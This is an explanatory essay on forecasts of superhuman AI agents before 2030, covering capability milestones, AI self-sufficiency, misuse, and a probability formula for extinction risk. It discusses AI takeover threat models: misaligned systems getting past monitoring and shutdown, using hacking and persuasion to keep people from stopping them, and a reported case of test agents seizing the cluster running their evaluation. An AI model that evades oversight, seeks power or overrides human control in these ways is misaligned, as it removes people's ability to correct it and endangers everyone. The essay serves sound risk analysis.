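# Forecasts of superhuman AI agents before 2030 and what they imply for near-term extinction risk

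## What a forecast of extinction before 2030 claims

Some researchers who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) believe it could cause human extinction, and some of those think this could happen before 2030. The early dates depend on a second kind of forecast, about AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. If agents outperform people within a few years, especially at building better AI, the dangers these researchers describe could also arrive within a few years. If agents don't reach that level until 2045, it is hard to see how the same dangers could kill everyone in 2029.

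The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after three years of training models there and at its rival OpenAI, and explained why in a thread on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...", as quoted in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), backed him on 9 September. Hubinger put his own estimate of the risk at ">10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

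Coxon gave a date but no probability, and he was describing what other people thought *could* happen. Hubinger gave a probability for a window that runs to September 2036. Charles (2026), in *AI Insider Says 'Superintelligence' Could Wipe Out Humanity by 2030*, and International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* both kept to Coxon's date. But Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's number and credited the result to Coxon, although the article's own summary attributes the figure to Hubinger and gives the window as a decade. Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* mistakenly moved Coxon's date later, changing his "end of the decade" to "the next decade".

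Moving the deadline from ten years away to the end of 2029 changes the claim a good deal. If a 10% risk over ten years were the same in every month, only about 3.4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2029, but Hubinger gave no reason to think the risk is spread evenly. He considers the risk from present models low, as Hindustan Times also reported, and worries about superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) that arises when AI systems improve AI systems in an accelerating loop. On that view, the danger stays small until the loop gets going and then rises steeply, so the ten-year figure is consistent with almost none or almost all of the risk falling before 2030.

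### Four claims and a deadline

Anyone who predicts that AI will cause human extinction before 2030 is making four claims at once:

1. An AI capability arrives that is great enough to endanger everyone. Candidates run from AI that can take over AI research up to full superintelligence. Coxon told CNN that current models fall short, in remarks that International Business Times carried: they might damage infrastructure, but they cannot outsmart people to the degree that extinction would require.
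2. The systems are misaligned, so that they pursue goals nobody intended, or people misuse them, for instance to design a biological weapon.
3. The systems, or the people using them, succeed against human resistance. They would have to get past monitoring and attempts at shutdown, and past whatever governments do once they notice.
4. Everyone dies, or so many people die that the species cannot recover.

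All of it has to happen by 31 December 2029, about 37 months after the start of December 2026.

Each claim can be false even if the earlier ones are true. A very capable system might be aligned, or be misaligned but get caught, or take control and leave people alive. Someone who is sure that superhuman agents will arrive in 2028 has committed only to the first claim. Extinction requires every claim to be true, so its probability can be no higher than that of the least likely claim.

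The deadline matters more than it may seem because every step toward extinction takes time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes several periods that people conflate when they discuss how long is left: the time until a system with some capability exists, until it affects the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, until the point of no return (when human decisions can no longer change the outcome), until a visible takeover, and until everyone is physically dead. He treats death as a clearer endpoint than the point of no return, which may be blurred.

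A forecast of extinction before 2030 is true only if the deaths happen before 2030. If a superhuman AI researcher appeared in late 2028, humans lost the ability to change course in the summer of 2029, and the deaths came in 2031, the forecast would be false, even though the outcome would be as bad for the people involved as any that has been forecast. A forecast of one of these events can be mistaken for a forecast of another. In November 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave roughly a 50% chance that the point of no return, when humans can no longer change course, would come by 2030. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists that statement in a history of his dates for human-level AI. A careless reader could mistake it for a 50% chance of extinction by 2030, but it was only about the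 point of no return.

### Extinction, takeover, catastrophe and p(doom)

Takeover means that AI systems gain control that humans can no longer reverse, whether or not anyone dies. It can happen without extinction if the systems have some use for people or no reason to kill them. Extinction could also happen without takeover, if a group of humans released an engineered disease. Catastrophe is a vaguer term, but forecasting questions often set the threshold at the death of 10% of humanity. At today's population, that is more than 800 million people. Over seven billion would still be alive, so the odds of catastrophe should be higher than the odds of extinction, perhaps far higher.

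Public warnings do not always keep these outcomes separate. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. This is a warning of catastrophe, or of something close to takeover. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted him and called so early a date an outlier even among people who fear AI. LBC reported that Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of extinction "or similarly bad" outcomes in his reply to Coxon, so it is unclear how much of his worry is about extinction itself.

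The loosest term is p(doom), a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes some kind of doomsday. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. People also usually state their p(doom) without a date.

That same article makes it easy to pick up a date that nobody supplied. It opens with researchers acknowledging some chance that AI kills off humanity "in the next decade", and further down it lists odds: 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. None of the four comes with a time limit, and Amodei's is for a "catastrophic outcome", not for extinction in particular. After that opening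 most readers will take all of them as odds for the next ten years. A reader who has also seen "2030" in a headline may take them as odds for the next three. Yet Hinton could hold his 10% to 20% and think that almost none of it falls before 2030. (He also told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess.)

### How to read a timeline forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated capability. A complete timeline is a probability distribution over dates, but people usually quote a single year, which can be either the mode or the median. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the capability has arrived. The median tends to be later than the mode because the capability cannot arrive before today but could arrive in 2060 or never, which gives the distribution a long late tail.

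Newspapers have confused the mode of a forecast, its single most likely year, with its median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, the group's modal year. When the group released a new forecasting model some months later, *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* compared that mode with the new model's output at median settings and reported the difference as a change of mind. They also presented the output as Kokotajlo's view, although the settings were those of his colleague Eli Lifland, who expected later dates. The AI Futures Project objected to both the comparison and the attribution. Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but the like-for-like change was in his median, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

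When the question is about an early date, the probability a forecaster gives to the early years matters more than the median. In July 2022 Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches top human experts across the board) was about 2050, but he still gave it a 20% chance by 2036. By December 2024 his median was 2032. A median of 2032 can still leave a substantial chance of AGI before 2030, though to a casual reader it sounds like a prediction that nothing decisive will happen this decade.

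A forecaster in December 2026 might give the middle of 2032 as the median date for an event. The probability that the event happens before 2030 then depends on how widely the forecast spreads around that date. The table shows this probability for three illustrative distributions. The narrow and wide forecasts are lognormal curves, a standard choice for waiting times with a long late tail. The third assumes a constant monthly chance of the event, given that it has not happened yet.

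| Shape, each with its median at mid-2032 | Middle half of the probability | Likeliest moment | Chance by 31 December 2029 | Chance by 31 December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | late 2030 to autumn 2034 | spring 2031 | 12% | 27% |
| Wide | autumn 2029 to late 2037 | end of 2028 | 28% | 38% |
| Same chance every month | spring 2029 to early 2038 | immediately | 32% | 40% |

Even in the narrow forecast, the probability of a date before 2030 is about one in eight. In the wide forecast, the most likely date is three and a half years before the median, so two journalists could correctly report the same forecast as "2028" and "2032". Conversely, a forecaster whose median is the middle of 2029 still gives a large minority of the probability, often 40% or more, to dates after 2029.

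The last two columns show how much the choice between "before 2030" and "by 2030" can matter. "Before 2030" ends on 31 December 2029. "By 2030" can mean the same thing or include all of 2030, and in the narrow forecast the extra twelve months more than double the probability. When a forecaster has said only "2030", AI Futures Project assumes the middle of the year. It lists Kokotajlo's median as the end of 2029 in August 2025 and as December 2030 in January 2026. Both could be rounded to the nearest year or loosely quoted as "2030", but only the earlier one puts half of his probability before 2030.

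Many forecasts are also conditional. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. Coxon told the BBC that he saw a strong chance of everyone dying soon if progress does not slow, according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*. Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman have all endorsed some form of slowdown. Nobody knows whether one will happen, but for anyone who thinks it possible, a forecast that assumes no slowdown overstates the chance of early arrival.

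### AI in December 2026 and the evidence about dates

The newest frontier models include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz found Astra cleverer than its predecessors but in many ways less useful (*AI #197*), and recommends Fable 5.2 for the hardest tasks (*AI #195*). METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reported on 5 November that progress at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones noted that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase at its own laboratory.

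Forecasters use five kinds of evidence about when more capable agents will arrive. They extrapolate measured trends, chiefly in the length of tasks that AI can complete. They build simulation models and write scenarios around them. They look at measurements from inside AI companies, such as those METR and OpenAI have published, and at what the companies' employees expect. They also collect predicted dates from experts and experienced forecasters through surveys and forecasting platforms.

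These five sources are not independent. METR's report alone led Lifland and colleagues to bring their dates forward. In August, the most bullish of them had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance before 2029, and by November all of them thought 2027 likely. Mowshowitz considered the same report and kept his probability for 2027 below 50%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, that AI is well below the curves the forecasters extrapolate and that the gap is widening.

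All of this evidence concerns the arrival of a capability. There is much less to measure about whether the systems would be misaligned, whether they would overcome human resistance and whether everyone would then die. On those questions, forecasters have arguments, some early evidence from how present systems behave, and direct estimates of extinction from forecasting tournaments.

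## Which AI capability would have to arrive first

Forecasters predict dates for several milestones on the way to superhuman AI. Many of the earliest dates are for AI that can replace human programmers, or something close to it. Such a system could not kill everyone by itself, but it matters because it would help build more capable AI. To judge what a forecast implies about extinction before 2030, we need to know which capability it refers to and what would still have to happen after that capability arrives.

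### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project divides the path to superintelligence into steps, beginning with the automated coder (AC). Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an AI company as having an AC when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software, even if the engineers might still be useful. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) also limits the AC to 5% of the company's computing power. The group's older milestone, the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027*, was harder to reach because it had to match a workforce with thirty copies of every engineer, each as good as the company's best and thirty times faster.

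An AC affects extinction risk mainly by speeding up AI research. Researchers have an idea, turn it into code, run an experiment and interpret the result. An AC speeds up the coding, but experiments still need computing power, and somebody still has to decide which ones are worth running. An AC does not threaten anyone's survival directly, although it would probably be good at hacking, which draws on the same skills as coding, and could do expensive damage.

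The AI Futures Project calls that judgement "research taste". It includes choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) has the research taste of the best human researcher and can also do all the coding. A company with a SAR would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland and colleagues focused their November forecast on the SAR, whereas the group's update in early 2026 had led with the AC.

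A SAR also couldn't kill everyone by doing research, but its research could determine what happens later. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a SAR, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. It might give its successors goals that no human chose, and human researchers might no longer be able to follow its work. The decisive mistake would then come before any system could take over. It is uncertain how quickly the successors would arrive. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, superintelligence sometimes follows within months, and sometimes progress stalls until the company gets more computing power.

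Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. To meet the AI Futures Project's test, it must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The test covers only remote work, so a TED-AI could pass it and still have no way to change a broken pump in a power station. Ryan Greenblatt considers the test slightly too easy even for desk work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he also requires the AI to beat top experts in every important field of research that people can do remotely.

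Superintelligence (ASI) has to be much better than the best humans. The AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a gap between the ASI and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. For AI research, the group measures these gaps in standard deviations. If a company's best researcher were three standard deviations above its median researcher, a superintelligent AI would be six above the best and nine above the median. In a normal distribution, about one person in nine quintillion is that far above the median.

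### Why "AGI" dates are hard to use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much looser term. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses it to mean AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Ajeya Cotra, who works on AI forecasting at METR, told 80,000 Hours about a panel in New York where the moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can. He asked who thought it more likely than not by 2030, and seven or eight people raised their hands. Cotra did not, and she thinks people have weakened the definition as the term has become popular. Around the end of 2025, the writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI already. Cotra disagreed, saying that the model couldn't, for example, run a profitable vending machine.

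A 2023 survey of AI academics shows how much a question's wording can change forecasts, even without any disagreement about the facts. The AI Futures Project reports that the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. But jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that were better at every task could do every job, and the second date should be no later than the first. The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using "AGI" in its own forecasts.

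"Transformative AI" means AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. That impact depends on how fast businesses adopt the AI as well as on its capabilities. A system inside a single company's data centre could be dangerous before it has transformed anything, so a forecast that transformative AI will arrive late doesn't rule out dangerous AI arriving early.

More careful definitions reduce the problem without removing it. In Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra writes that a change of definition can easily double or triple a median forecast when the milestone seems only a few years away. She separates three thresholds in any sector of the economy:

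- *Adequacy*: without humans, the machines could still produce something, however slowly. No major sector has ever reached this. If nobody could do farm work, the tractors would stand still and everyone would starve.
- *Parity*: losing the AI would hurt output more than losing all the humans.
- *Supremacy*: output would rise if the humans left, as in chess, where a human partner only gets in a computer's way.

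The AC is a parity milestone for coding. Supremacy is much further along, though it may be what people imagine when they hear that AI has "automated" coding. Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which she defines as everything needed to make and run AI, from chip factories to power plants. An AI company could reach parity in research while production still depended on people almost everywhere.

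### Would a takeover need superintelligence?

Takeover-capable AI is AI that could succeed in a takeover if it tried. People disagree about where it falls among the milestones above.

Christiano, the alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, has in mind something close to full superintelligence. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he was worried about systems "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have very little chance of controlling. His example of a takeover is AI overpowering governments and making the decisions in an area that humans used to control, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Alexander's threshold is also high. He thinks humans would probably lose the ability to stop AI only after AI smarter than top human geniuses has spread widely through the economy, or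 after the arrival of a still stronger superintelligence that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled its own labs and factories.

The case for such a high bar is that the AI would face a lot of opposition. Governments have armies and police, control the electricity supply, and would have other AI systems to help them. They could exploit any serious weakness in the AI. For example, if it could break into computers but couldn't keep people from cooperating against it, governments could disconnect the machines it was using.

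A takeover may not require superiority at almost everything. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano lists the advantages he thinks AI would have over humanity: hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. A system could have all of these and still be mediocre at other work, such as architecture. Christiano expects broad ability because he expects AI to automate its own development and improve at nearly everything, but that doesn't show that a narrower system would fail. A large number of agents could also make up for less ability in each one. Christiano talks about billions of agents that think much faster than people, but a few million at the level of top experts might already be more than a government could handle.

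The point of no return might come when AI is superhuman only at research, hacking and persuasion. Alexander doesn't adopt this view, but he offers it as a reason that point might come sooner than he expects. A superhumanly persuasive AI could talk people out of stopping it even if it hadn't yet spread through the economy or become superintelligent in other ways. Research ability could also help, since the AI could design a successor with the skills it lacked.

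The strongest real example so far involves hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the company Hugging Face and took over the computer cluster that was running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an AI takeover would. He thinks it differed mainly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The attack is good evidence that agents can do serious, coordinated hacking before they are superhuman at most other things. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because the agents also lacked a great deal of ability. A government that loses a computer cluster still has its army, and its officials can meet without computers. AI would have to achieve much of the rest through persuasion, and nobody has seen it persuade a whole government to stand aside.

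Whether an AI is takeover-capable also depends on the rest of the world. A system that could defeat the computer security of 2026 might fail in 2029 against defenders with equally good AI. The same system would be more dangerous if a company had already put it in control of the company's research and security, so no single score on a capability test could mark the threshold. I expect takeover to become possible somewhere between a SAR and ASI, with TED-AI as a plausible middle case, though none of the arguments is conclusive.

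### Can AI survive without people?

Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people currently supply. Cotra argues that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before they killed the last humans, because otherwise they would destroy themselves as well. They would not have to be self-sufficient to take over.

She defines self-sufficient AI as a population of AI systems, together with the machines it depends on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first, robots would have to maintain the power stations and data centres. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to house them. An AI that was very good at all these jobs would not count if nobody had built the robots, so this milestone depends on deployment as well as ability.

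Cotra's argument holds only if the AI wants to keep running and understands what it depends on. A system that was indifferent to its own survival, or that overestimated its robots, could kill everyone and then stop working a few weeks later when the power failed. Still, in most explanations of why an AI would attempt a takeover, it has goals that it must survive to achieve, and a competent system of that kind would have good reason to wait.

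Cotra accepts that AI could control the world while people still did essential physical work. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project described one way that work could shift to robots. Companies could convert car factories to make robots, and superintelligent AI could coach unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones. The AI would still need human workers during this period, so takeover could come years before extinction.

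Cotra debated how long self-sufficiency would take with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics for years. She thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty years, his median is fifty years, and he allows a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, disagree mainly about these points:

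- *Bodies or brains.* Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet mostly because their software isn't good enough, in which case smarter AI would help quickly. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind. Human hands have a huge number of touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days.
- *Scale.* Lee expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots. He points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years earlier and still aren't everywhere.
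- *Unwritten knowledge.* If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have a financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that more intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.
- *Shortcuts.* Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines with the help of laboratory workers. Lee thinks that might take decades.

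Lee's sidewalk robots show how slowly physical technology can spread, but they had thin profit margins, and robots that relieved a shortage of AI chips would not. For a deadline as close as 2029, I find production numbers more persuasive. Cotra says that factories make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year and that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. If factories make 10,000 in 2026 and double production every year, they will have made 150,000 by the end of 2029. To reach even one million, they would have to more than quadruple production every year. Other machines could do some of the work, but self-sufficiency before 2030 seems to need either an extraordinary industrial effort or one of Cotra's shortcuts.

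Forecasts from early 2026 also put this kind of capability after the deadline. According to Redwood Research, Cotra's median for parity in AI production, a higher bar than bare self-sufficiency, was mid-2032. Greenblatt's median was late 2034 for a version that also includes winning wars. Both forecasts came before METR's November report on faster progress at Anthropic, so Cotra and Greenblatt may now expect earlier dates.

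The AI might not need to be fully self-sufficient if it could manage with a small number of captive workers. Cotra raises the possibility that it would need only thousands of people, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because mines, forests and cables are spread across the world and robots would keep running into jobs they couldn't finish. The number affects whether the result would count as extinction, because a few thousand people under permanent guard would have little hope of rebuilding the species, while tens of millions could recover if the takeover ever ended.

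### Misuse without superhuman agents

People could also use AI to kill on a large scale, most obviously by getting help with a biological weapon. This would not require an automated coder, let alone an AI with goals of its own, so it could happen before 2030 even if superhuman agents did not arrive until 2045.

The AI researcher Gary Marcus thinks AI could make cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation worse, but he sees no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports his view without his reasons in *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, but there are good reasons to distinguish catastrophe from extinction. A biological attack that killed 99% of people would still leave more than 80 million survivors. Some would live in remote places, some would be resistant to the disease, and many would isolate themselves once they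 knew about it. Human attackers would probably die or lose their ability to organise, like everyone else. A superhuman AI could keep looking for survivors after the first attack, which is largely why it is a more plausible cause of extinction.

Very few people want to kill everyone, and doing so would be much harder than mass murder. Misuse therefore adds more to the risk of catastrophe than to the risk of extinction. Suppose there is a 2% chance of AI misuse killing a tenth of humanity before 2030, and one in fifty such disasters would lead to extinction. The extinction risk from misuse would then be 0.04%. Both numbers are guesses, and someone who thinks engineered diseases could reach everyone would choose a higher second number. But only very pessimistic guesses would bring the risk near 10%.

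If superhuman agents arrive late, this small misuse risk makes up most of the extinction risk from AI before 2030. The delay might reduce it too, since slower AI progress could mean less help for attackers. If agents arrive early, people could also misuse them, so misuse risk depends partly on when they arrive. Even so, a large estimate of extinction risk before 2030 has to come mainly from agents far more capable than today's.

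### Working back from the end of 2029

The dates in the table are based on fast progress after each milestone: six months from AC to SAR, six from SAR to TED-AI, three from TED-AI to ASI and six from ASI to the last deaths. These illustrative assumptions are near the fast end of what forecasters consider possible, and slower steps would make every deadline earlier. Greenblatt's median gap between parity in AI research, a milestone close to SAR, and TED-AI was about 21 months, which would require a SAR by about the middle of 2027. Takeover-capable AI has the same date as ASI because both rows allow six months for the deaths, although takeover might become possible before ASI.

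| Milestone | What it permits | What must still follow for extinction | Roughly the latest arrival that leaves time before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Faster coding and faster AI research | AI that can also direct the research, then much more capable successors | March 2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI research without humans | Successors able to take over, misalignment or misuse, then a successful attack | September 2028 |
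| TED-AI | Nearly all remote work at the level of top experts | Enough power over the physical world, possibly through human workers or a stronger successor | March 2029 |
| Superintelligence | Plans and inventions beyond the best humans | A motive to kill or disregard people, access to physical means, and the deaths themselves | June 2029 |
| Takeover-capable AI | Permanent control over humans | An actual takeover, then a decision or side effect that kills everyone | June 2029 |
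| Self-sufficient AI | Survival of the AI after humans are gone | A takeover, if it has not happened already, and the deaths | Late 2029, if the takeover has already happened |

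## How an arrival date becomes an extinction probability

To turn a forecast of takeover-capable AI into a probability of extinction before 2030, a forecaster has to treat each possible arrival year separately, since an earlier arrival leaves more time before the deadline. The calculation needs four inputs:

- *Arrival*: the probability that takeover-capable AI first appears in a given year.
- *Conditional risk*: the probability that extinction eventually follows, given an arrival in that year. "Eventually" includes deaths in 2035 or 2060.
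- *Lag*: in the cases where extinction does follow, the probability that it comes soon enough to be complete by 31 December 2029.
- *Other risk*: the probability that AI causes extinction before 2030 without any takeover-capable AI, for instance because it helped somebody design a disease.

### The formula

The law of total probability combines these inputs. It splits the future into cases that don't overlap and that cover every possibility, multiplies the probability of each case by the probability of the event in that case, and adds the results. For example, if there is a 30% chance of a storm tomorrow, and an airline cancels 50% of its flights in storms and 2% otherwise, the chance that it cancels a given flight tomorrow is (30% × 50%) + (70% × 2%), or 16.4%.

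Here the cases are the possible arrival years for takeover-capable AI: 2027, 2028, 2029, and "later or never". (Ignoring the last weeks of 2026 changes little.) The "later or never" case adds nothing to the probability of extinction before 2030, because takeover-capable AI won't exist by then. For each of the other years, we need the probability that extinction follows arrival and happens before 2030. This is the conditional risk (the chance that extinction ever follows) multiplied by the chance that the lag between arrival and extinction is short enough. A separate term at the end covers extinctions that don't require takeover-capable AI.

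Write *a* for arrival, *r* for conditional risk, *f* for the chance that the lag fits and *m* for the other risk, with a small *t* for the year. Then:

P(extinction before 2030) = Σ aₜ × rₜ × fₜ + m, summed over t = 2027, 2028 and 2029.

The formula follows from the rules of probability, so people who disagree about extinction before 2030 must disagree about the numbers that go into it. The conditional risk is specific to the year of arrival because an early arrival may be more or less dangerous than a late one.

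The conditional risk and the chance that the lag fits are each at most 100%, so the sum can't exceed the total chance of arrival before 2030. Someone who gives takeover-capable AI a 15% chance of arriving by then can consistently give extinction a 20% chance only if at least five of those percentage points come from the other risk.

### An invented example

The numbers below are made up to show how the formula behaves. They leave out the other risk.

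| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival | Chance that the lag fits | Conditional risk | Chance of extinction before 2030 by this path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 50% | 25% | 1.25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 25% | 25% | 0.94% |
| 2029 | 15% | 5% | 25% | 0.19% |
| Total | 40% | | | about 2.4% |

The three lag figures come from a single belief about how long extinction takes. An AI that arrives in mid-2027 has two and a half years before the deadline, one that arrives in mid-2028 has one and a half, and one that arrives in mid-2029 has six months. So this forecaster thinks roughly half of all lags are shorter than two and a half years and only one in twenty is shorter than six months.

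As a result, late arrivals add very little to the extinction probability. Arrival in 2029 is one and a half times as likely as arrival in 2027, but it contributes less than a sixth as much.

If every arrival comes one year later and the lag and the conditional risk stay the same, the chance of arrival is 10% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 15% in 2030. Arrival in 2030 is too late to count. The chance of arrival before 2030 therefore falls by a little over a third, from 40% to 25%, while the extinction probability falls by two thirds, from about 2.4% to about 0.8%.

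Nearly nine tenths of this fall comes from the arrivals that still happen before 2030, because each now has one year less in which extinction could follow. The rest comes from the 2029 arrivals, which the delay pushed past the deadline and which had contributed only 0.19 percentage points.

The extinction figure therefore depends on how the chance of arrival before 2030 is spread across the years, even if everyone agrees about the total, the lag and the conditional risk. A 40% total gives an extinction figure of 2.9% if it is spread as 15%, 15% and 10% over the three years, but 1.6% if it is spread as 5%, 10% and 25%.

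The forecaster in the example also believes there is a 10% chance (40% × 25%) that takeover-capable AI arrives before 2030 and eventually kills everyone. More than three quarters of that probability is for extinction after 2029, so quoting 10% as the risk of extinction this decade would overstate it by a factor of four. Even if takeover-capable AI were certain to kill everyone eventually, these arrival and lag figures would give only a 9.5% chance of extinction by the end of 2029.

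A small risk from misuse would hardly change these figures. The earlier guess of 0.04% would leave the original figure at about 2.4% and raise the figure with the delay from 0.81% to 0.85%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He split the argument for AI catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities.

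He estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070, which he defines loosely as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Extinction would count, but so would a permanent loss of control that left everyone alive. He considered what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

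| Premise, to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
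| The problem grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith did not claim much precision for the result. It ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and by May 2022 he had raised that estimate to more than 10%.

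His first premise corresponds to the arrival term in the formula, and the other five together give the conditional risk, about 8%. He did not need a separate term for the lag because his deadline was almost fifty years away. Most arrivals would leave decades for the remaining steps, and he could account for late arrivals within the later premises. With a deadline three years away, the lag may matter as much as any other factor, and it would be easy to overlook if it were included in another term.

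### The case against multiplying premises

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distrusts this style of estimate and calls the mistake behind it the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, as told in *multiple stage fallacy*, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to at most 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%, and he won the nomination.

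A 2% forecast can be reasonable even if the unlikely event then happens. Yudkowsky objects to the 50% that Silver assigned to the later stages. A Trump who had already got through four stages was evidently a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so Silver should have given him much better odds in the fifth. Silver knew that he had to use conditional probabilities, but it is hard to imagine a surprise vividly enough to change one's mind as much as the real event would.

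The formula allows the same mistake. It doesn't assume that arrival and lag are independent, but a forecaster who fills it in one column at a time may assume so by accident and get a number that is too low. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to turn out fast or slow. If it is fast, takeover-capable AI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, and half of all lags are short enough to fit. If it is slow, the AI can't arrive in 2028, and no lag would be short enough anyway. On average, there is a 15% chance of arrival in 2028 and a 25% chance that the lag fits, the same numbers as in the table. Multiplying them gives 3.75%. But every 2028 arrival happens in the fast case, where the lag fits half the time, so the right answer is 7.5%.

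Nate Soares, also of MIRI, applied the objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which includes Carlsmith's replies. He thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If so, the fifth premise is very likely once the fourth has come true, and Carlsmith's 40% for the fifth is too low. Carlsmith was somewhat sympathetic and said he had been thinking of revising that premise. But he doubted that such links exist throughout the argument. For example, how hard alignment is seems to have little to do with when AI arrives or how well society responds.

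Soares also objects to the number of steps. People who want to look reasonably unsure tend to choose probabilities near 50%. Multiplying six of those gives about 1.5%, whatever the subject, while multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a shorter version of his argument. It had three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and also came to about 5%. That is a weak check, because he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

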